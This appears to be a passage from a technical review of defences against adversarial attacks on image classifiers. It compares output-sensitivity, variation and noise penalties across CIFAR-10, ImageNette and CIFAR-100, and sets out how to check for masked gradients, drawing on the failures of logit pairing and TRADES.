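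| 0.2 | 89.49% | 70.49% | 4.29% | 42.80% | 1.78% |
| 0.5 | 89.57% | 70.29% | 17.44% | 51.04% | 5.94% |

Accuracy under the spatial and recolouring attacks rose with every increase in λ, while ℓ2 accuracy hardly changed. Union accuracy, the share of images classified correctly under all twelve attacks, rose only slightly in absolute terms and was still below 6% at λ = 0.5.

The 48.23% for λ = 1 comes from the first table and can't be added to this series, because the spatial attack seems to have been stronger in the second set of tests. Dai and colleagues report an ℓ∞-trained network with λ = 0.5 in both tables. It is almost certainly the same network, since its clean accuracy is 83.18% in both and its ℓ∞ accuracy is 51.49% and 51.47%. Its spatial accuracy, however, is 34.78% in the first table and 19.50% in the second. Spatial accuracies can therefore be compared within a table but not between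 the two sets of tests.

The effect of the penalty also depends on which attack the network was trained against. Dai and colleagues repeated the λ series for networks trained against each of the other attacks. With spatial, Gabor noise, snow, pixelation, elastic, wood-grain, glitch or kaleidoscope training, union accuracy stayed below 0.1% at every λ, usually because the network had almost no accuracy under ℓ2 or ℓ∞ attacks. The penalty still improved some individual results. For a network trained on kaleidoscope patterns, accuracy rose from 0% to 27.92% under the spatial attack and from 0.80% to 63.33% under recolouring, while clean accuracy barely changed (96.03% to 95.71%). Its accuracy under ℓ∞ remained at 0%.

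### Variation, noise and features

In 2022, Dai and colleagues penalised variation instead of output sensitivity. Noise penalties use the logit distance between the clean image and one randomly perturbed copy, without searching for the largest change. In 2025 experiments, Dai and colleagues compared all of these penalties with output sensitivity as additions to initial adversarial training on CIFAR-10.

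| Training attack | Penalty | λ | Clean | Accuracy under the training attack | Spatial | Union of the twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | none | 0 | 91.08% | 70.02% | 0.79% | 0.10% |
| ℓ2 | variation | 0.2 | 89.99% | 70.38% | 13.41% | 5.40% |
| ℓ2 | output sensitivity | 0.5 | 89.57% | 70.29% | 17.44% | 5.94% |
| ℓ2 | uniform noise | 5 | 88.34% | 66.66% | 26.22% | 6.23% |
| ℓ2 | Gaussian noise | 0.5 | 86.89% | 68.19% | 16.54% | 4.18% |
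| ℓ∞ | none | 0 | 85.53% | 50.98% | 6.34% | 1.31% |
| ℓ∞ | variation | 0.2 | 82.58% | 51.53% | 18.98% | 5.08% |
| ℓ∞ | output sensitivity | 0.5 | 83.18% | 51.47% | 19.50% | 5.52% |
| ℓ∞ | uniform noise | 5 | 78.04% | 40.59% | 42.25% | 8.36% |
| ℓ∞ | Gaussian noise | 0.5 | 80.65% | 46.12% | 34.57% | 6.28% |

Penalizing variation and penalizing output sensitivity gave similar results. This fits the theory, since variation is between one and two times the sensitivity, so a variation penalty with λ = 0.2 is about as strong as a sensitivity penalty with λ between 0.2 and 0.4. Searching for output sensitivity takes less computation than searching for variation.

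The noise penalties did as well as the searched penalties on the union of attacks and often better on the spatial attack, but they reduced accuracy under the attack used in training. In ℓ∞ training, uniform noise lowered ℓ∞ accuracy by more than 10 points and clean accuracy by 7.5 points. Raising the noise level had a similar effect to raising λ.

The uniform noise, which Dai and colleagues draw from between −2 and 2, reaches far outside the threat set, as the Gaussian noise does. If pixels are scaled from 0 to 1, a typical noise vector for a CIFAR image has length 64, more than the distance between an all-black and an all-white image (55). The penalty then compares the logits of a photograph with those of near-pure noise, so its benefit must come from limiting how much the network's logits vary in general. Using noise also saves little time here, because it removes only one pass out of about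 14.

A defender can apply the penalty to features instead of logits. On the ℓ2-trained CIFAR-10 network, Dai and colleagues compared a logit penalty with λ = 1 and a feature penalty with λ = 5:

| Penalty | Clean | ℓ2 | Spatial | Union of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 91.17% | 69.70% | 2.08% | 1.24% |
| logits | 89.43% | 69.84% | 48.23% | 31.27% |
| features | 83.70% | 63.10% | 26.57% | 20.16% |

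The feature version was worse in every column, plausibly because it also penalises movement in feature directions that the final layer ignores, although a smaller λ might have done better. By the end of the four-attack sequence described next, which fine-tunes the model on further attacks, the feature penalty (λ = 5) had higher union accuracy than the logit penalty (37.15% against 34.92%) but lower clean accuracy (83.94% against 87.62%).

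### Adapting to a sequence of attacks

Dai and colleagues designed their 2025 experiments around a defender who learns of new attacks after deploying a network. Their target allows a higher loss for a short grace period after each discovery and requires a lower loss afterwards, so both the speed of an update and the robustness of the updated network matter. In the main experiment, the defender trains a CIFAR-10 network against ℓ2 attacks and then learns of spatial, ℓ∞ and recolouring attacks, in that order. After each discovery, the defender fine-tunes the latest network for ten epochs.

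They compared three ways to choose the training perturbations during fine-tuning:

- *Newest attack only.* Every batch uses the attack that the defender has just learned about.
- *Sampled attack.* Each batch uses one known attack, and attacks that currently do more damage come up more often. The slides of Dai and colleagues give the rule, which Croce and Hein proposed in 2022 for ℓp attacks. Each attack's probability is its running error divided by the sum of the running errors. With running errors of 20%, 20%, 40% and 20%, the third attack gets 40% of the batches.
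- *Worst attack.* For each image, the defender runs every known attack and trains on the perturbation with the highest loss.

When the penalty is on, it uses the same attack as the rest of the batch. The theorem behind the penalty uses the sum of the sensitivities for two attacks, but training lowers only one at a time to save computation.

Three more networks were trained from scratch on all four attacks at once. One used the worst attack for each image, one used the average loss over all attacks, and one used a random attack for each batch.

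| Method | Clean | Average over the four attacks | Union of the four | Hours for the three updates | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| newest attack only | 90.41% | 42.26% | 2.49% | 7.5 | 16.1 |
| newest attack only, with penalty | 90.45% | 46.01% | 19.20% | 10.7 | 21.9 or 27.9 |
| sampled attack | 86.64% | 54.41% | 29.44% | 7.0 | 15.7 |
| sampled attack, with penalty | 87.62% | 58.85% | 34.92% | 9.7 | 20.8 or 26.9 |
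| worst attack | 83.64% | 57.71% | 36.02% | 18.1 | 26.8 |
| from scratch, worst attack | 84.30% | 54.18% | 37.44% | – | 61.1 |
| from scratch, average loss | 87.77% | 54.50% | 30.39% | – | 51.6 |
| from scratch, random attack | 86.32% | 54.27% | 30.76% | – | 13.2 |

Adding the penalty to sampled fine-tuning raised union accuracy by 5.5 points and clean accuracy by 1 point. The resulting union accuracy was 1.1 points below that of worst-attack fine-tuning and 2.5 points below that of the best network trained from scratch, but both had lower clean accuracy and lower average robustness.

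The penalised runs have two totals because the preprint by Dai and colleagues gives two times for the same initial training, 17.17 hours in the main text and 11.15 in an appendix, with identical accuracies. The lower time is more plausible. It implies that the penalty lengthened initial training by 34%, which is close to the increase predicted by counting passes and within the 26% to 57% range for the other dataset and attack combinations. The higher time implies 98%. The appendix time is also 35% below the main-text time, whereas the gap is 2% to 9% for the other full training runs and zero for every ten-epoch fine-tuning run.

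At 20.8 hours in total, sampled fine-tuning with the penalty takes six hours less than worst-attack fine-tuning. At 26.9 hours, it takes the same time and gives a slightly lower union accuracy. Dai and colleagues report "little overhead in training time" in the abstract of the published version. The penalty added about 38% to fine-tuning time, which is small compared with the time added by switching to worst-attack training.

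For a defender who must respond quickly, the time per update matters more than the total. A penalised update took 2.9 to 3.5 hours, however many attacks were known. Worst-attack updates took 4.0, 5.6 and 8.5 hours, because each new attack adds a search for every image. According to the slides, each penalised update is more than three times as fast as retraining from scratch. This is true even for the fastest retraining method, which uses a random attack per batch and took about 11 to 13 hours each time. The last penalised update was about 17 times as fast as worst-attack training from scratch.

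The case for training in sequence is weaker if the defender knows all four attacks from the start. Random-attack training from scratch reached 30.76% in 13 hours, while sampled fine-tuning without a penalty reached 29.44% in nearly 16 hours.

More fine-tuning also helped. With 25 epochs per update, the sampled method with the penalty reached 36.83% union accuracy after 22.6 hours of updates. Worst-attack fine-tuning for 25 epochs reached 36.87% after 44.3 hours.

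### Forgetting earlier attacks

Fine-tuning on a new attack tends to reduce robustness to the old ones. Fine-tuning the ℓ2-trained network only on spatial perturbations lowered its ℓ2 accuracy from 69.70% to 45.45% without the penalty, and from 69.84% to 62.22% with the penalty in both stages. In the next update, which used only ℓ∞ perturbations, spatial accuracy fell from 54.50% to 11.17% without the penalty and from 61.50% to 47.33% with it.

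The penalty slows forgetting but does not replace continued training on the old attacks. Over the whole sequence, penalised fine-tuning on only the newest attack ended at a union accuracy of 19.20%, compared with 29.44% for sampling all known attacks without a penalty. A defender normally still has the old attacks and can keep training on them.

The penalty also improved accuracy against attacks that had not yet been added to training. After the update on spatial perturbations, the best unpenalised method reached 51.08% accuracy under recolouring. The penalised networks reached 63.31% when updated with sampling and 70.87% when updated on the newest attack only.

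### Other starting attacks and datasets

Dai and colleagues repeated the experiment with ℓ∞ as the first attack, followed by spatial, recolouring and ℓ2 attacks, and ran both sequences on ImageNette and CIFAR-100. The table gives the final union accuracy over the four attacks after ten-epoch updates.

| Dataset | First attack | Sampled | Sampled, with penalty | Worst attack | From scratch, worst attack |
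|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 29.44% | 34.92% | 36.02% | 37.44% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 37.23% | 38.24% | 41.48% | 37.44% |
| ImageNette | ℓ2 | 36.31% | 42.62% | 41.40% | 55.31% |
| ImageNette | ℓ∞ | 50.55% | 51.95% | 54.19% | 55.31% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2 | 10.57% | 8.11% | 14.55% | 18.74% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞ | 15.83% | 15.96% | 18.61% | 19.15% |

On every dataset, starting from ℓ∞ without a penalty gave higher union accuracy than starting from ℓ2 with one. When the first attack was ℓ∞, the penalty added at most 1.4 points to the final result. The penalty's headline gain on CIFAR-10 therefore depends on an unfavourable starting point, and a defender who knows both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks gains more by starting with the right one. Dai and colleagues call the choice of first attack an interesting open question.

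Dai and colleagues describe the penalty's gain on ImageNette as generally much smaller than on CIFAR-10. This is true of the earlier updates in the ℓ2 sequence, where the penalty added 2.6 and 3.8 points to the union accuracy over known attacks, compared with 7.7 and 6.7 on CIFAR-10. By the last update the gain was 6.3 points, slightly more than on CIFAR-10, but the penalised network was still almost 13 points below the one trained from scratch.

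The penalty failed on CIFAR-100. In the ℓ2 sequence it lowered the final union accuracy by 2.5 points, and in the ℓ∞ sequence it barely changed union accuracy but lowered clean accuracy from 62.44% to 57.56%. In initial training it raised spatial accuracy only from 4.21% to 6.16% and lowered clean accuracy by 4.2 points. In one case it made forgetting much worse. After the ℓ∞-trained network had trained on spatial perturbations alone, its ℓ∞ accuracy was 15.43% without the penalty and 3.81% with it.

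Dai and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the dataset, on which even clean accuracy is only 60–70%. The choice of λ may also have contributed, because they used λ = 0.5 unless otherwise stated, and a weight that works well with ten logits may not work well with a hundred.

### Where in training the penalty helps

To test the two stages separately, Dai and colleagues trained ImageNette networks on one of the twelve attacks and fine-tuned them on a second, covering all 144 combinations. When both attacks were of the same type, the second had a larger radius or strength. They applied the penalty in only one stage and compared the union accuracy over the two attacks with that of a run without the penalty.

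Using the penalty only in initial training improved union accuracy after fine-tuning for most pairs. Dai and colleagues suggest that the penalised network starts fine-tuning with higher accuracy on the new attack. Output sensitivity and variation gave more consistent gains than noise.

Penalizing output sensitivity only during fine-tuning again raised union accuracy for most pairs of attacks, by up to 8.7 points for a network trained on spatial attacks and then fine-tuned on kaleidoscope attacks. It lowered clean accuracy, and accuracy on the first attack rose for some pairs and fell for others. Variation gave much less consistent gains in this setting, and noise reduced union accuracy for many pairs.

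Dai and colleagues suggest that noise lowers accuracy on the attacks used in training in exchange for accuracy on unseen attacks. In initial training, the drop affects one attack, while the gains on unseen attacks can be large. During fine-tuning, the defender trains on both attacks and the score covers only those two, so the score includes the full drop and none of the gains on unseen attacks.

### The cost in clean accuracy

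Most of the penalties lowered clean accuracy, but by widely varying amounts. In the 2025 experiments, initial training with the sensitivity penalty lowered it on CIFAR-10 by 1.7 points with ℓ2 attacks and 2.8 with ℓ∞ attacks. The drops were 4.2 and 5.6 points, respectively, on CIFAR-100, and 1 point or less on ImageNette. The 2022 variation penalty could lower clean accuracy much more. On CIFAR-10, it raised the union accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 2.48% to 12.59% and lowered clean accuracy from 82.83% to 72.91%, a loss of about one point of clean accuracy for each point of union accuracy gained.

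The 2022 paper also combined the variation penalty with perceptual adversarial training, which searches for perturbations limited by a neural network distance trained to match human judgements of similarity. Dai and colleagues report that adding the penalty improved robust accuracy against attacks based on that distance by 21% over perceptual training alone.

In 2025, Dai and colleagues linked the drop in clean accuracy to their bound, since the penalty narrows the gap between the clean loss and the loss under attack. But the gap could also narrow because the loss under attack falls, with no rise in the clean loss. A more direct explanation is that an insensitive network also responds less to the details that tell similar classes apart, as with ℓ2 classifiers. The larger drop on CIFAR-100, which has many similar classes, fits this explanation but does not prove it.

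Wang and Liu attribute part of the trade-off to pushing the logit change too low for difficult images. They trained a ResNet-18 adversarially on CIFAR-10, attacked it, and measured the mean squared difference between clean and perturbed logits. The logits changed less when the attack succeeded than when it failed. The order was reversed in networks trained on clean or randomly perturbed images and tested with random perturbations. Wang and Liu conclude that adversarial training already makes the outputs stable enough for images on which the attack succeeds, and that reducing the logit change further only stops the network from using information in the perturbation to place its decision boundary well.

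The small logit changes may have another explanation. An image near the decision boundary has a small margin, so a small logit change is enough to flip the decision. Its logits may also be small overall, because the network is unsure about it. Comparing logit changes without dividing by the margins cannot distinguish this explanation from "better learning". Under either explanation, a penalty that treats all images alike keeps reducing logit changes that are already small.

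The alternative penalty encourages the logits to change at a constant rate between the clean and the adversarial image, rather than to change little. It penalises the difference between the logit change from the clean image to the midpoint and the change from the midpoint to the adversarial image. A linear classifier has a penalty of zero, whatever its output sensitivity, because its logits change at a constant rate. The method therefore doesn't limit output sensitivity.

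Wang and Liu added this term to four adversarial training methods on three datasets with ℓ∞ attacks. Clean accuracy rose in 11 of the 12 combinations and fell by 2.5 points in the other. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose in 10. For ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy went from 82.92% to 83.20% and robust accuracy from 46.74% to 48.00%. These tests used the same kind of attack as training, so they don't show whether steady change protects against new attacks as well as a direct penalty on output sensitivity did on CIFAR-10.

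## Checking that a fall in sensitivity is real

A sensitivity penalty lowers the logit distance that a search finds during training. That distance can fall because the logits move less, or because the network has changed so that the search misses the large movements. In the second case, an attacker with a better search can still move the logits as far as before.

### How training can defeat the search

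Suppose a network has one input with a clean value of 0, which the attacker may move anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5. The only logit that changes is 20 · max(0, |x| − 0.4). It is flat until the input has moved by 0.4, then rises to 2.0 at ±0.5, so the output sensitivity is 2.0. PGD from a random start begins on the flat part 80% of the time, where the gradient is zero and the search does not move. One start therefore finds a logit change of 0.4 on average, and the best of ten starts finds 1.79.

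Gradient descent on a penalty can produce shapes like this one. Each update uses only the perturbation that the search found, so it flattens the network there but doesn't target regions the search never reaches. Meanwhile, keeping the input details that make the network sensitive may lower the classification loss.

A network on which gradient search fails in this way has masked gradients. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found them in seven of nine defences accepted at a 2018 machine learning conference. Those seven relied on components that necessarily make the gradient unreliable, such as operations without a derivative or random changes to the input. The paper's new attacks broke six of these defences completely and one partially. A sensitivity penalty contains no such component, so any masking must come from training.

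One-step searches are particularly easy to defeat, as catastrophic overfitting shows. *SORA* (2026) reports that in catastrophic overfitting, accuracy under PGD drops to 0% within a few epochs. The collapse doesn't happen in every run. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports three runs of a one-step method with different random seeds. In one run, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 47% to 16% at epoch 37, while the other two finished with about 49% under AutoAttack. In the training used by Dai and colleagues, the ten-step attack on the classification loss does not test the penalty's one-step search.

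### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that an attack is failing because of masked gradients. Each has a counterpart for a sensitivity search.

| Sign in an attack on accuracy | Sign in a search for sensitivity |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats a many-step attack | One step finds a larger logit distance than many steps |
| An attack without access to the network's gradients beats PGD | Perturbations found without gradients move the logits farther than PGD's |
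| An attack with no limit on the perturbation leaves some accuracy | With all valid images allowed, the search finds less than the distance to some other test image |
| Random points include adversarial examples that PGD missed | Random points move the logits farther than PGD's |
| A larger radius doesn't raise the success rate | Measured sensitivity falls when the radius grows |

The third check needs no special attack. If the attacker may produce any image, the threat set contains the whole test set, so output sensitivity is at least the largest logit distance between the clean image and any other test image. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) notes that accuracy should fall to 0% under an unlimited attacker, who can turn every image uniformly grey. PGD failed to reduce accuracy to 0% on one published defence.

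The last row needs care because sensitivity can legitimately stay level as the radius grows, as it does for a constant network. It can't fall, because the larger ball contains the smaller one.

Plotting the loss around an image, usually along the sign of the loss gradient and a random direction, can also reveal the problem. A jagged surface has many local peaks where PGD can stop. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) found such a surface for a defence that processes each image randomly. Fixing the random choices made the surface much smoother, but a significant local minimum remained. The plot covers only two of thousands of directions, so a smooth surface is weak evidence that the search works.

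Passing all five checks doesn't prove that a fall in sensitivity is real either. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, built a randomised defence that showed none of these signs, although masked gradients were the main source of its apparent robustness.

### The claims for logit pairing

Logit pairing is the best-known output penalty that appeared to work and then failed under stronger attacks. Besides adversarial logit pairing, Kannan and colleagues proposed two versions that take less compute. Clean logit pairing penalises the squared distance between the logits of two randomly chosen clean training images, which usually belong to different classes. Logit squeezing penalises the length of the logit vector.

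Kannan and colleagues included clean pairing to test the effect of the penalty by itself, and were surprised by how well it did. Clean pairing and squeezing need no adversarial search, so they add very little computation to ordinary training. Both worked best with Gaussian noise added to the training images. On MNIST, squeezing gave 86.4% accuracy under PGD, compared with 93.2% for adversarial training. The main claim was that adversarial pairing gave 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 3.9% for adversarial training. The ImageNet attacks were targeted, meaning that the attacker tries to produce a particular wrong class.

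None of these methods penalises the maximum logit distance over the threat set. Adversarial pairing uses only one point in the set, and the other two methods don't use the set at all. In the worked example, squeezing penalises the length of the logits (2, 0.5, 0), which is 2.06. Pairing the example's input with (0.1, 1) penalises a squared logit distance of 3.49. Subtracting 5 · sin²(10πx₁) from the first logit leaves both penalised quantities unchanged, because the sine is zero at both inputs. But after this change, lowering x₁ from 1 to 0.95 drops the first logit from 2 to −3.1 and changes the decision.

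The original attacks were also weak. On ImageNet they took at most 10 steps of 2/255 within a radius of 16/255, so they could move at most 1.25 radii. On MNIST they took 40 steps of 0.01 within a radius of 0.3, so they could move at most 1.33 radii. Crossing the ball takes 2 radii, so neither attack could reach every point in the ball from every start. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged that they had no proof of robustness and that other researchers might develop stronger attacks.

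### What stronger attacks found

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked the ImageNet network that Kannan and colleagues had released. Raising the number of PGD steps from the default of 20 to 100 reduced accuracy significantly. With up to 1,000 steps, accuracy under targeted attack fell to 0.6%, and 98.6% of the attacks produced the chosen class. Under untargeted attack, where any wrong class counts as a success, accuracy was 0.1%.

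Plots by Engstrom and colleagues showed that logit pairing sometimes lowered the loss close to the image and made the loss surface around it bumpier. PGD needed more steps than on an ordinary network, but it still succeeded. They also point out that, unlike adversarial training, the method applies the classification loss to clean images and trains on targeted attacks, which are easier to resist than untargeted ones.

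Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but said that their published figures came from different, unreleased networks. The experiment therefore shows that the released network is not robust, but nobody outside the original team could test the others.

In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) trained their own networks with all three penalties and tested them on 1,000 images per dataset. On MNIST, the default attack took 40 steps of 0.01, the longer attack took 200 steps of about 0.2, and the strongest repeated the longer attack from 10,000 random starts. On CIFAR-10, with a radius of 16/255, the default attack took 10 steps of 2/255, the longer attack took 400 steps of 4/255, and the strongest repeated the longer attack from 100 starts.

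| Dataset | Training | Default attack | Longer attack, larger steps | With many restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | clean pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| MNIST | squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| MNIST | adversarial pairing | 96.0% | 93.8% | 88.9% |
| MNIST | adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | clean pairing | 2.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | squeezing | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
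| CIFAR-10 | adversarial pairing | 23.6% | 11.7% | 10.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | adversarial training | 16.0% | 7.6% | 6.7% |

For squeezing on MNIST, using more and larger attack steps lowered apparent robustness by 32 points, and adding restarts lowered it by another 34. The loss surfaces had many local peaks, and for some images very few of the 10,000 starts reached a high loss. If one start in 1,000 succeeds, 100 starts find an adversarial example about 10% of the time, and 10,000 starts almost always find one.

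Mosbach and colleagues also tried SPSA, an attack that estimates slopes from the network's outputs instead of computing gradients. It reduced the accuracy of the network trained with squeezing to 54.1% on MNIST, making it a much stronger attack than the default PGD but much weaker than PGD with restarts. An attack that estimates slopes can stop at the same local peaks as PGD, so avoiding exact gradients isn't enough to check that a fall in sensitivity is real.

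Adversarial pairing did better, keeping 10.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the strongest attack, compared with 6.7% for training on perturbed images only and 7.3% for an equal mix of clean and perturbed images. The 4-point gap over perturbed-only training is about three standard errors for 1,000 images, though variation between training runs could add uncertainty. Adding pairing to perturbed-only training didn't improve accuracy, which went from 6.7% to 6.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 88.0% to 85.7% on MNIST. Mosbach and colleagues say it is unclear whether the gains come from real robustness or from the distorted loss surface.

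Adversarially trained networks have small logits, so squeezing, which penalizes large logits, looked promising. Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks*, found that adversarially trained networks also differ from ordinary ones in which images they classify confidently. Within a class, 11.8% of images had a very different confidence rank in the two kinds of network, compared with 1.1% between two adversarially trained networks. Squeezing does not reproduce these differences. Some researchers still claim that squeezing combined with Gaussian noise gives substantial robustness.

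### Masked gradients in TRADES

TRADES resembles the sensitivity penalty more closely than clean pairing or squeezing does, because its search maximises a difference between clean and perturbed outputs. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained networks with it on CIFAR-100 and found gradient masking in some runs. The two runs below used the same settings but different random seeds.

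| Attack | Regular run | Unstable run |
|---|---|---|
| none | 53.6% | 55.9% |
| ten-step PGD | 24.4% | 28.7% |
| APGD on cross-entropy | 23.9% | 19.2% |
| APGD on a ratio of logit differences | 21.3% | 18.9% |
| FAB | 21.7% | 19.2% |
| Square | 24.3% | 12.2% |
| AutoAttack (the last four combined) | 20.3% | 10.4% |

APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision. Both use gradients, while Square tries random changes to the image and uses only the network's outputs. Square was the weakest of AutoAttack's four parts on the regular run and by far the strongest on the unstable one. The unstable run did better against ten-step PGD, even though it had half the robust accuracy of the regular run.

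Li and colleagues counted a run as unstable if accuracy under ten-step PGD exceeded accuracy under Square by at least 8 points. With batches of 256 images, this happened in all ten runs with the penalty weight β = 1, in seven of ten with β = 3 and in none with β = 6. Weaker penalties, smaller batches and higher learning rates all made masking more likely.

In the unstable run, accuracy on perturbed training images sometimes exceeded accuracy on clean ones, which should not happen if the search works. At the same time, the gradient of the divergence term spiked while the gradient of the clean classification loss stayed steady. Li and colleagues conclude that the network overfitted to the perturbations from its own search. They contrast this search with the one in ordinary adversarial training, which compares outputs with labels. Dai and colleagues use both kinds of search, and the one that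 uses labels may make masking rarer.

Li and colleagues detect the problem with a convergence score called FOSC. If the attack stops at x*, where its objective has gradient G, the score is the largest value of (x′ − x*) · G over all x′ in the threat set. This is a first-order estimate of how much more the objective could increase, so a large value shows that the attack stopped too early. A small value does not show that the attack found the maximum. In the worked example, a search stuck at δ = (0, 0.5) has a score of exactly 0 because the gradient points straight out of the ball, yet it has found only half of the true sensitivity.

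### How Dai and colleagues tested the sensitivity penalty

Dai and colleagues used the full AutoAttack, including Square, for ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations in their main tables. To save time, they compared penalty types and weights using only targeted versions of APGD and FAB. Both of these attacks use gradients, so they could miss the kind of masking that Square exposed in TRADES. One penalised network apparently went through both tests, and its ℓ∞ accuracy was almost identical in the two, which is some reassurance that the shorter test didn't miss masking in that network.

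The largest gains were on spatial and recolouring attacks, which Dai and colleagues tested with 20-step gradient searches. The spatial attack seems to have been weaker in the tests that produced the headline accuracy of 48.23%, so that figure probably overstates robustness. In the harsher tests, the penalty still added 13 points of spatial accuracy for ℓ∞ training and 17 for ℓ2 training.

The gain is more believable because initial training never ran a spatial search, so the network could not overfit to one. However, a network that is flat close to each image could slow down any gradient attack, including a spatial one. The penalty also shrinks the logits. If the attack's objective includes a smoothness term, smaller logits give that term more influence, so the attack produces gentler distortions.

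Four tests, run on networks with and without the penalty, would largely settle the matter:

- Run the spatial and recolouring attacks for 100 and 1,000 steps, with several step sizes, at least 100 random starts, and the logits multiplied by several constants. Multiplying the logits does not change any decision.
- Search over pixel displacements and colour functions without gradients, keeping random changes that raise the loss. *STBA* (2024) develops a spatial attack of this kind for attackers who can make only a limited number of queries.
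- Apply distortions that succeeded on the unpenalised network to the penalised one.
- Try a grid of rotations and shifts. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017) found that the loss is so uneven over these that gradient attacks are "powerless". A grid works because there are only three parameters. The displacement field for a CIFAR image has 2,048 numbers, so a grid cannot replace the other tests.

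If the penalised network is still much more accurate than the unpenalised one after all four, the gain is real for practical purposes. If its accuracy falls to nearly that of the unpenalised network, most of the gain came from the weak attack.

### A checking procedure

1. *Vary the search settings.* Repeat the sensitivity measurement with a grid of step sizes and with step counts from 10 to 1,000, and do the same for accuracy under attack. For comparison, *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) reports accuracies of 59.22%, 59.11% and 59.08% for one robust network under 20, 100 and 500 steps. A drop of several points means that the shorter searches were inadequate.

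2. *Add restarts.* Continue until the average sensitivity levels off. Also measure the logit distance at every adversarial example that a classification attack has found. In the worked example with radius 0.7, a search stuck on the second axis reports a sensitivity of 0.7. An attack on the decision finds δ = (−0.6, 0.3), where the logits have moved by 1.24, so the search has clearly failed.

3. *Use attacks that don't need gradients.* Run Square on the classification loss and again on the logit distance. Add random points and perturbations made for other networks. If any of these beats PGD on a noticeable share of images, return to the first two steps before trusting the average.

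4. *Compute certified bounds where feasible.* An upper bound involves no search, so masked gradients cannot make it too low. The fall is real on images where the penalised network's upper bound is below the unpenalised network's measured sensitivity. If the bounds are too loose on a large network, smaller networks trained with the same penalty and smaller radii are more practical, but they only indirectly support a claim about the large one.

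5. *Measure accuracy across perturbation sizes.* Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, combine attacks that look for the smallest perturbation that changes each decision. One run then gives accuracy at every radius. This matters for comparisons, because 17 of their 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places in the ℓ2 ranking as the radius varied. Their ensembles come in three sizes, with 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes through the network per image. More passes can only lower the curve, so a penalised network whose cheap curve is already below the other network's full curve needs no further testing. At AutoAttack's usual radii, the largest ensemble was at least as strong on 28 of 39 comparisons, but only on 5 of 13 for ℓ∞, so AutoAttack is still worth running. Scionis and colleagues use only gradient attacks and warn that their results aren't reliable for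 networks with masked gradients, so these curves cannot replace Square. For spatial and colour attacks, *MultiRobustBench* (2023) tests each attack type at 20 strengths.

6. *Report enough for others to check.* Besides the usual settings and statistics of a sensitivity measurement, show how the result changed as the steps and starts increased, and say whether the logit changes were centred. Add the margins, clean accuracy, and accuracy under each attack and under all of them together. Give the result for every random seed, because an average over seeds can hide a single run that masked its gradients. Release the trained networks as well, so that other researchers can attack the ones behind the published figures.
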